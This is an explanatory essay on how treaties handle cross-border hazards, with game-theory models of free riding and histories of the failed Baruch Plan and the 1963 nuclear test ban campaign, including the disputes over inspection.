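# International cooperation on shared environmental and technological hazards: the historical precedents

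## What a treaty on a shared hazard has to overcome

Some environmental and technological hazards cross borders. Fallout from a nuclear test drifts over countries that have no nuclear weapons, and sulphur from one country's power stations makes lakes in another acidic. Since 1945 governments have tried to control such hazards mainly through treaties, which are written agreements that are binding under international law on the states that join them. Scientists and campaigners have usually pushed governments to make these treaties. The treaty that protects the ozone layer ended nearly all production of the chemicals it first covered, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades after the first climate treaty. People who argue for or against an international agreement on artificial intelligence now cite this record as evidence, and much of their disagreement is about why some treaties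 worked.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969, sets out the general rules for making treaties. Delegates first negotiate a text. At a large conference, a two-thirds vote is enough to adopt it unless the participants choose a different rule. They often do, and under a consensus rule any participating state can block a decision. Governments then sign. A state that has signed must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, and does not yet have to carry out the terms.

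That duty comes with ratification, a state's formal consent to the treaty's obligations, which follows signature and usually a vote at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must agree, so a president can sign a treaty that the country never joins. The political scientist Joshua Busby, in *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy*, treats approval at home as a higher bar than a leader's public promise.

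A treaty may not bind a state for years after that state ratifies it, because treaties usually take effect only once a set number of states have ratified them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35 ratifications. Britain deposited its own in June 1971, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's official print of the convention (1980), but the convention did not take effect until January 1980. Negotiators on environmental hazards often add another stage by writing a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures, and later a protocol under it, which sets specific duties. States ratify each separately, so a state can join the convention without accepting the protocol's duties.

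Most treaties also let a party withdraw, and so stop complying, after a notice period that is often a year or less. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that this makes membership the basic problem, because how strictly a treaty punishes members who cheat matters little if nothing deters them from leaving.

No one can force a state to join a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not joined unless that state agrees to them. An injured country can take the offender to the International Court of Justice, but according to a chapter from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the Court can neither compel the offender to defend itself nor make it accept punishment. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders when it finds a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent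 members can veto them, and those five include some of the largest sources of these hazards.

### Ten countries and one hazard

Suppose ten identical countries share a pollutant, and each can either cut its emissions or not. A cut costs the country that makes it 5 units and gives each of the ten countries, including that one, cleaner air worth 1 unit. Each cut therefore produces a total benefit of 10 units at a cost of 5, so the group as a whole gains from it.

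Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 5 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 5, a gain of 5. A country that cuts alone receives 1 and pays 5, so it loses 4. If the other nine are already cutting, the tenth gains 5 by joining them and 9 by abstaining. Abstaining is better by 4 however many others cut, because a country's own cut always costs it 4 more than it brings in. If all ten governments reason this way, nobody cuts and every country ends up with 0.

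A state free rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Game theorists call a situation with this structure a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

A penalty of more than 4 for staying out, such as lost trade, makes cutting the better option for each country whatever the others do. If the penalty is 5 and nine other countries cut, a country gets 4 by staying out and 5 by joining them.

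A change in the benefit also works. The benefit to the country making the cut might rise from 1 to 6, for example if its smoke mostly harms its own people, while the benefit to each of the others stays at 1. A country acting alone would then receive 6 and pay 5, gaining 1 without a treaty. A fall in the cost would have the same effect. If a new technology brought the cost of a cut below 1, no country would have a reason to abstain.

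| Other countries that cut | Result if it cuts | Result if it abstains | Result if it abstains and pays a penalty of 5 | Result if it cuts and its own benefit is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| 9 | +5 | +9 | +4 | +10 |

In practice the members have to impose the penalty themselves, so its size depends on how many of them there are. Suppose a country gains 4 by staying out, and each member can inflict a loss of 1 on an outsider. Four members can then only cancel the gain, and it takes five to make joining the better choice. The treaty is stable both when no country has joined and when every country has, and the hard part is getting from the first state to the second. Barrett notes that joining such a treaty resembles a coordination game, in which every player wants to do what the others are doing.

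Some scholars think most international problems have that friendlier structure from the start, which would mean that cooperation needs little enforcement. Barrett agrees that many do. Pollution of a shared sea or atmosphere generally does not, because a country can gain by not cutting its own pollution even when all the others cut theirs.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Since no outside authority will impose penalties, a treaty has to rest on threats that its members would want to carry out. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, worked out how much such a treaty can achieve. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

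The most obvious threat fails this test. In the ten-country example, nine members could threaten to stop cutting if the tenth leaves. But the nine would still gain 4 each (9 minus 5) if they carried on and nothing if they stopped, so the tenth has little reason to believe them. The folk theorems, a group of results in game theory, show that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation, but they assume that the players carry out a punishment once it is due. Barrett objects that governments renegotiate treaties all the time, and that once they are free to do so, full cooperation may be out of reach for three or more countries.

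The FAO chapter gives a numerical example of Barrett's model. There are again ten identical countries, but each now chooses how much to cut, and each further unit costs more than the last. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The ten countries earn total net benefits of 38,000 with no treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation. Full cooperation does not last, because each of the ten members earns 20,000 and one that leaves earns 32,600. Countries continue to gain by leaving until only three members remain. Those three then earn 4,600 each and the seven outsiders 6,200 each, and an outsider that joined would drop to 5,600. The total is 57,200, about 12 percent of the way from no treaty to full cooperation.

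Each of the three members stays because the others would cut less if it left. This punishment is mild and needs no special treaty clause. Where many countries share the hazard, one departure does the remaining members little harm, so they have little reason to respond and the punishment is weak.

The figure of three depends on the assumed cost and benefit curves, and others give anything from no members to full membership. But the FAO chapter reports that when many countries share a resource, a large membership appears only where cooperation would add very little to what they do anyway. The model also doesn't explain which three countries would join, since each would rather be one of the seven that stay out, though differences between real countries make that easier to settle. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where there is most to gain, because the temptation to free ride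 then calls for stiff penalties, which also hurt the countries that impose them.

Small groups of neighbouring countries have better prospects because they deal with each other constantly and can repay both favours and harm. Payments can bring in countries that would otherwise lose by making cuts, but Barrett argues that they do little for enforcement, since something must then keep the rich countries paying. Negotiators can also ask less of each country, as an undemanding treaty that every country joins may achieve more than a demanding one that only a handful join. Free riding then continues inside the treaty, with every member doing too little.

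### Campaigners, experts and timing

The model takes each government's costs and benefits as given. A good deal of treaty politics consists of people trying to change them.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described one such group, the transnational advocacy network, in their 1998 book *Activists beyond Borders*. Its members are campaigners, experts and sympathetic officials in several countries who work together for a shared cause. Keck and Sikkink's best-known idea is the boomerang. Activists whose own government represses or ignores them pass their information to allies abroad, who get foreign governments or international bodies to press that government.

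Sikkink (2005), in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, later argued that the idea applies to countries where domestic politics is closed to activists but international institutions are open to them. When the reverse is true, as for environmentalists in a democracy who face the World Trade Organization, activists go abroad mainly to defend laws they have already won at home. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) adds campaigns that international organisations start, then take to local groups after being blocked at the international level.

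In the ten-country example, a campaign would add a penalty for refusing that appears in no treaty, such as lost votes or a damaged reputation. The size of that penalty is hard to estimate in a given case. Busby warns against attributing success to the campaigners' skill, since some problems are easier than others and opponents organise too. In Busby's account, more depends on gatekeepers, the officials whose agreement a policy needs. When rich governments promised in 1999 to cancel more of the debts of poor countries, Congress still had to fund the American share. The singer Bono went to see Jesse Helms, the conservative chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a fierce critic of foreign aid, and Helms came to support the debt relief.

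Experts influence a different quantity, the benefit a government believes it would get from a cut. The standard account of this influence is the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opens a journal issue on epistemic communities. These are groups of experts whose shared understanding of a problem shapes what governments think is in their interest. Haas's definition is fairly demanding, requiring members to share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for valid knowledge, and a practical programme for dealing with it.

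Specialists gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government that faces an invisible or highly technical hazard may not know where its interest lies, so it asks specialists how the harm occurs and what each policy would do. If specialists in several countries give the same answer, national policies tend to converge. A government that put its own benefit at 1 may learn that it is nearer 6. The specialists' influence lasts longer where they take posts in ministries and international secretariats.

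Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states limits experts' influence. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War found that experts agreed only on matters at some distance from the political fight. *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012) criticizes later research for focusing too narrowly on scientists, although Haas had said plainly that other professionals could belong to epistemic communities.

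John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about timing in Washington policymaking. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises the theory. Three streams run more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists have worked up, and political conditions such as the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which the three can come together. Policy entrepreneurs, people who spend time and money promoting a favoured proposal, try to join them. A warning shot, meaning an event that makes a larger future danger vivid without itself being a global catastrophe, can open a window. Many windows close unused because attention moves on before anyone has a workable proposal, so a proposal often has to be drafted before the event that opens the window.

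Getting an idea onto the agenda is also not enough. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when a government formally takes up the idea, and a treaty needs many governments to do so. DeLeo and colleagues report that a review of more than 300 articles using the theory found a shared vocabulary but no shared definitions. With terms that loose, it is easy to find a policy window behind any success after the fact.

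### Three measures of success

Success can mean that states agreed on a text, that they changed their behaviour, or that the hazard shrank. Writers on treaties do not always say which they mean. Busby specifies that a campaign succeeds when a country ratifies the treaty or approves the money, and treats later compliance as a separate matter. That is a sensible measure of a campaign's power, but it does not show whether the hazard shrank.

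On any of these measures, the treaty's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Without an agreed text, states might have passed national laws or made a smaller deal with much the same content. Fewer states might even have made a stronger agreement. Busby points out that campaigns succeed easily when they ask for what governments wanted to do anyway.

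The same trap is harder to avoid with behaviour. In the version of the example where a country's own benefit is 6, all ten countries would ratify and comply perfectly, but the treaty would have changed nothing because all ten would have cut without it. States tend to join treaties that ask for what they would have done anyway, and this selection effect makes treaties look more effective than they are. States generally comply with their treaties. Barrett observes that custom and concern for reputation may explain this, but that the duties may also be too weak for any state to want to break them.

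A country can meet its treaty limit for reasons that have little to do with the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of Bulgaria. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, required Bulgaria to hold its emissions 8 percent below those of a base year. In 2005 they were 47 percent below, largely because the economy had restructured after communism. Conversely, a country whose emissions rise may still be holding them below the level they were heading for.

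A treaty can change its members' behaviour without reducing the hazard. If five of ten countries join and close their dirtiest factories, but the same production moves to the other five, the members' emissions fall and the total does not. Economists call this leakage. A treaty's effect is also hard to measure, because a recession or a new technology can shrink a hazard without one, and a hazard that grows under a treaty might have grown faster otherwise. The effect on accidents is even harder to measure, because a decade with few accidents may just be luck.

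Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so each of these comparisons rests on an estimate. Researchers can project earlier trends forward, or they can compare members with similar non-members. The second method is less safe than it looks because states choose whether to join, often for reasons that also affect how much they pollute.

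## The failed plan to put atomic energy under international control, 1945–1949

The first attempt to control a technological hazard after the Second World War produced no treaty whose effects could be measured, so this section examines why it failed. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. Over the next four years it negotiated with the Soviet Union and others at the new United Nations about who should control atomic energy, which then meant both weapons and power stations. By the time the talks ended, the Soviet Union also had a bomb.

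### From petitions to lobbying

Scientists raised the problem before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and to open talks on controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing it had gone well, but that Roosevelt had mostly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

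In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, made another case for international control. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science. It also argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would hardly trust it when it later asked them to give the weapon up. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. For international control, it suggested that governments could either ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make a bomb, which would also rule out atomic power, or allow production and account for every pound of uranium mined. The army kept the report secret, and its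 censors inked out a sentence. In August American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The bombings revealed the weapon's existence, and the scientists could now address the public. Local groups at the project's laboratories united in late 1945 to form what became the Federation of American Scientists. About thirty scientists went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judged that they gained influence well beyond their numbers. In 1946 the federation published *One World or None*, an inexpensive book of essays in which Bohr, Albert Einstein and others explained the bomb and argued for international control.

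Their immediate target was the May–Johnson bill, a domestic measure backed by the military that would have given the armed forces a strong role in running atomic energy. Most rank-and-file scientists opposed it, although Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, supported it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. News of Soviet atomic spies nearly led to the defeat of McMahon's bill in early 1946, but President Harry Truman signed a version of it in August, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army.

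The victory reduced the movement's influence abroad. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control. The new law also kept strict limits on sharing atomic information with other countries.

Public opinion was less helpful than the movement's fame suggested. In polls from September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. The scientists spent much of their time explaining that there was no single secret to keep, and that building a bomb took uranium, factories, money and skilled people.

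### The Acheson–Lilienthal design

The scientists had more success in shaping the official American proposal. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his under secretary, Dean Acheson, and the committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were three company executives and Oppenheimer, who taught the others the physics and wrote much of the draft.

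In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected their first and most obvious idea, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check. Making fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs involves mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge the operators' intentions. One plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, checking people as well as instruments. The inspectors would have to understand the work as well as the operators did, yet few able scientists would want a career spent looking for bad faith. Each country's fear that others were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat first.

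The consultants based their alternative on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so every practical route to a bomb started with uranium ore. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or manage all dangerous activity worldwide. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors, and could run some power stations under supervision.

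This arrangement would make an inspector's job much easier. A government that opened its own uranium mine would break the treaty, whatever it meant to do with the ore. The consultants called this a "red light". Other governments would not have to prove that the government planned to build bombs, and they could act some time before it was able to build them.

A government might also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, so the consultants wanted plants and stockpiles spread across several countries. If one country seized those within its borders, others could use theirs. The plan was meant to give everyone warning and leave nobody far ahead, though it did not make a bomb impossible. The Authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, because otherwise it might fail to recognise a new way of making a bomb.

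The plan would have left some power stations in national hands, relying on denaturing, or mixing bomb material with another isotope to make it useless as an explosive. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with a large technical effort, and thought that turning fuel diverted from one such station into a few weapons might take two or three years. Newspapers soon questioned even this limited protection, and the State Department responded with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued less than two weeks after the plan became public. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that history has not borne out. Their judgment is fairer for plutonium than for uranium, since most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, though a country with an enrichment plant can concentrate it again.

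### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and revised their work before taking it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The revised plan left more of the mining and refining to private industry. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

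Baruch's demand about the veto did a lot of damage for little gain. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the UN would already have broken down and a vote would not matter. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace added that the other parties would be free to respond as they chose, even by declaring war. But the Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN and relied on its veto, and Baruch had pressed the demand so hard in public that compromise became difficult.

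Baruch also settled when the United States would give up its bombs, which the consultants had left open. They had made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, and Acheson's covering letter had said that the United States need not stop making bombs at the outset. Under Baruch's plan, it would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system of control was working and punishments were in place. The early survey of Soviet uranium was already largely in the earlier report, though Zaidi and Dafoe treat it as one of Baruch's hawkish changes.

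The Soviet delegate, Gromyko, answered five days later. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed to ban the bomb first. According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violators. Only the United States had any stocks at the time. In July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko further explained that the Security Council, where the Soviet veto would apply, could impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

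### Who gives up what, and when

Both sides said they wanted a world without atomic weapons. They disagreed about the order of the steps, which determined who would be vulnerable if the agreement broke down halfway. The American plan left much of the timetable to negotiation, but its main stages were as follows.

| Stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | If the plan collapses at this stage |
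|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Some secret theory | Little | The United States has bombs, and a rival may have saved up to a year |
| Survey and control of uranium | More scientific knowledge, and control of its own ore | Secrecy about its deposits, and control of them | The United States has bombs and knows where Soviet uranium is |
| Transfer of production plants | Control of its plants, which stay on American soil | The right to build its own plants | The United States has bombs and can take back its plants |
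| Full control | Its bombs, its bomb-making and its weapons knowledge | Nothing further | Neither side has bombs, and plants are spread among countries |

In the ten-country example of shared pollution, a government that finds the others cheating can stop cutting its own emissions. Under the atomic energy plan, a government could not take back its most important concessions. If the Soviet Union expelled the inspectors, the Americans would still know where its mines and laboratories were, and could bomb them in a war.

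The United States could halt the process before the last stage without openly breaking its word, by saying that controls were not yet good enough. The text Baruch submitted in December let a UN commission judge when each stage was complete, and the Soviet delegate could count on very few votes on that commission. Gromyko (1946) forwarded the text to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

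The order of steps the Soviet Union proposed would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before any reliable system could show whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American leaders had sent most of their army home and saw the bomb as their answer to the Soviet troops in Europe. If they had discovered a violation, they could have built new bombs, but perhaps not before an attack.

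In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the US government's chief scientific organiser, had proposed moving by stages, but smaller, alternating steps were hard to arrange because the two sides had very different things to trade. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, so it could offer few instalments, and even announcing the number would have revealed a secret that its own war planners did not know. It was hard for the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy in stages, since one thorough survey might expose most of what mattered. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described the general difficulty that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can reveal enough to endanger the other. The two sides quarrelled again over inspectors on Soviet soil in the test ban talks a decade later.

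### The vote and the collapse

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946. In the last days of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The margin made little difference, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council.

Gromyko had cabled Moscow a text that banned making, possessing and using atomic weapons. Yet according to a US Energy Department history, the official Soviet reason for abstaining was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. This objection makes sense only as a complaint that the ban did not come first.

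The plan had failed by early 1947, though debate went on. That year Oppenheimer, having decided that no agreement with the Soviet Union was possible, asked Baruch's successor to withdraw the United States from the negotiations. In 1948 the Americans proposed that the Commission suspend its work. In the UN Security Council, the Ukrainian delegate, an ally of Moscow, objected that this would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima. The Chicago committee had expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had usually estimated twenty years.

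### Why it failed

Many historians think that Joseph Stalin would have refused any plan, and this is the best-supported explanation for the plan's failure. Stalin committed the Soviet Union fully to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. The documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the bomb either, so Stalin's refusal may have come partly from a judgement about the Americans.

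Others blame the American terms. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch's plan was propaganda from the start. Baruch and his advisers certainly preferred no deal to a weaker one, since they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By the middle of 1946 Truman too had lost interest in making concessions. This explains why the Americans did so little to find a compromise, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the plan failed. The consultants sincerely hoped their version would work, and it also required foreign access to Soviet territory while the United States still had bombs. But the Americans never made Stalin a more generous offer, so no one can know how he would have responded to one.

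Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that each of several causes was enough to prevent agreement. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have saved the plan, and consider much larger changes more likely to have done so, such as equal military power on both sides or a different Soviet leader. They acknowledge that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Their account of the sequencing problem is persuasive. It would have troubled even two sincere governments if they did not trust each other, and the two countries had little chance of solving it with Stalin in power and while they were quarrelling over Europe and Iran.

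The scientists could do little about this. They had won a hearing in Washington but had no allies in Moscow who could publicly press Stalin. In 1947 the physicist Leo Szilard published an open letter to Stalin in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that grew out of the movement. The main response came from the US Justice Department, which considered prosecuting Szilard for negotiating with a foreign government without permission.

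### What survived

Some of the technical ideas outlasted the plan. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 forum post on the episode's lessons for AI, describes the agency as much weaker than the authority planned in 1946. The agency leaves mines, reactors and enrichment plants under national control and relies on inspection, the arrangement that the consultants thought could not work alone.

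Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still track fissile material through each stage of use, much as the Chicago committee had suggested. The idea of a clear warning sign also survives in a narrower form. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material to the agency, so a secret stock breaks the rules even if nobody can prove what it is for. International ownership survives only on a small scale. Since 2019 the agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere, which gives them one less reason to build enrichment plants.

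## The campaign against fallout and the test ban of 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had expected a yield of about 8 megatons, but it was 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the later death of one of the crew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects 65 declassified American government documents, most of them previously unpublished. One of them, a military study from May 1954, concluded that a 15-megaton explosion could make about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life.

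Bravo was one of 231 tests that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that American scientists had lobbied for in 1946, ran the American tests and denied that fallout harmed anyone's health.

### From the bomb to the bone

A nuclear explosion produces more than a hundred radioactive isotopes. A large explosion throws some of them into the stratosphere, where winds spread them around the world before they come down, mostly with rain. Strontium-90 worried people most because the body treats it like calcium. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and it passes into their milk. Children who drink the milk build the strontium into their growing bones and teeth. It takes 28.7 years to lose half its radioactivity, and the particles it gives off can reach the bone marrow, where blood cells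 form.

*Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that the commission had been measuring strontium-90 in bones from autopsies since the early 1950s and had found more of it in infants and children than in adults. The commission had not asked the American families for permission, and few people outside the government knew about the programme.

Nobody could say with confidence how many people such small doses would harm, but even a tiny added risk of cancer could mean many deaths across the world's population. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling predicted that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects. Much later, a federal study estimated the cancer deaths from fallout in the United States alone. Burr and Montford report its estimate as more than 11,000, and Mangano reports it as 15,000. Either figure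 contradicts the commission's denials, though neither settles whether Pauling's worldwide prediction was right.

### Petitions, advertisements and milk

Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, circulated a petition in 1957 for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing, and thousands of scientists in dozens of countries signed it. He also wrote to political leaders. The Attic's *THE GENIUS, HIS WIFE, AND THE BOMB* quotes a letter to Jacqueline Kennedy warning that her children were laying down strontium-90 in their bones along with the calcium.

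In November 1957 the new National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, wrote the text. It called on all countries to stop testing immediately, both to end the contamination and to make a start on arms control. Many people who had no view on military strategy could support the demand on health grounds. Similar groups formed in Britain, Japan, West Germany and elsewhere.

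Women Strike for Peace began in 1961, after the Soviet Union and the United States had resumed nuclear testing. Its founders called a one-day strike for 1 November. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) gives the usual estimate of 50,000 women in 60 cities, but this figure came from the organisers, and the movement's own historian could not verify it. Members lobbied Congress, called for boycotts of fresh milk and sent 50 women to the disarmament talks in Geneva.

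Anti-communist investigators had already damaged SANE, so the women kept no membership list that could be seized. The House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of them in December 1962, but the hearing embarrassed the committee more than the movement. Supporters brought their children and handed the witnesses roses, and one witness told the committee that mothers setting out breakfast saw strontium-90 as well as milk.

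### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists could use baby teeth to measure how much fallout children absorbed. Teeth absorb and retain strontium as they form, and children shed them, so researchers would not need autopsies. In December the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, took up the idea, and the physician Louise Reiss directed the survey. Volunteers collected teeth through schools, libraries, churches and dentists, recorded details about each child, and sent the donor a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science".

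The committee had collected tens of thousands of teeth before its laboratory could measure them. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the laboratory at Washington University did not start work until 1961. The survey had about 300,000 teeth when it ended around 1970. In 1963 the committee announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951. Mangano gives a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and in 1963.

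Kennedy and the Senate could not have seen the fifty-fold figure before they approved the treaty. Children start losing their baby teeth at about six, so most teeth from children born in 1963 reached the survey around 1969 or later. The survey was a good record of past exposure, but measurements of milk gave much quicker warning.

The survey also did not measure illness. Levels had been close to zero before large-scale testing, so a fifty-fold increase did not show how many children would fall ill. In 2001 Washington University found 85,000 unused teeth in storage and gave them to Mangano's organisation, which campaigns on radiation and health. Its researchers reported that donors who had died of cancer by age 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their teeth as healthy donors. Mangano said the results were not yet conclusive.

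### The experts' report and the moratorium

The Soviet Union had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s, and in March 1958 it announced that it was stopping its own tests. President Dwight Eisenhower was interested in a ban, but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to start with the technical question of whether anyone could detect a country that cheated.

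Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and compared four methods: sampling the air for debris, listening for sound waves, recording tremors in the ground and picking up electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

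The report encouraged Eisenhower, and the next day, 22 August 1958, he offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries then hurried through some last tests, and negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. The moratorium that followed lasted almost three years without a treaty or any inspectors.

Within months, data from American underground tests appeared to undermine the experts' report. Air Force analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had assumed, which would have made it easier to pass off a secret test as an earthquake. The Soviet delegates rightly rejected the new figures, which were far too high. Some Air Force scientists also had doubts, but the work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

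Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, raised a more lasting problem. A bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, an effect known as decoupling. Eisenhower's science adviser explained that a country might weaken the signal of a 100-kiloton test by a factor of 200, making it look like half a kiloton. The theory survived close examination, but critics doubted that anyone would dig the hole, since even a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres.

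The political scientist Peter Haas expects experts to have the most influence when they agree, but American experts publicly disagreed about whether a test ban could be verified. The physicist Hans Bethe, who advised the White House, thought that monitoring stations and inspections together could verify one. Edward Teller, who directed a weapons laboratory, kept looking for ways to evade a ban. Officials on either side could find a distinguished physicist to support them.

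### How many inspections?

The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over each inspection. In 1959 Khrushchev suggested agreeing on a fixed number of inspections a year, which would make votes on individual cases unnecessary. The two sides then argued about the number.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
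| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 of them a year. If inspectors chose 20 of those 100 at random, a single secret test would have a 20 percent chance of being inspected, and a series of five tests would have a 68 percent chance of at least one inspection. With three visits, these chances fall to 3 percent and 14 percent. In practice, intelligence could have helped inspectors choose, though they might also have visited the right place and found nothing.

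The coverage that inspections provided depended as much on the number of earthquakes as on the number of inspections. Ten inspections would cover the same share of 50 unidentified tremors as 20 would of 100. By 1962 a new American research programme had found fewer small Soviet earthquakes than earlier estimates had suggested, which helps to explain why the United States could lower the number of inspections it demanded.

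Khrushchev objected mainly because he thought the inspectors would be spies, and not on statistical grounds. He later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into the country. The talks over the Baruch Plan had run into the same problem, with one government seeing inspection as a reassurance and the other seeing it as a threat.

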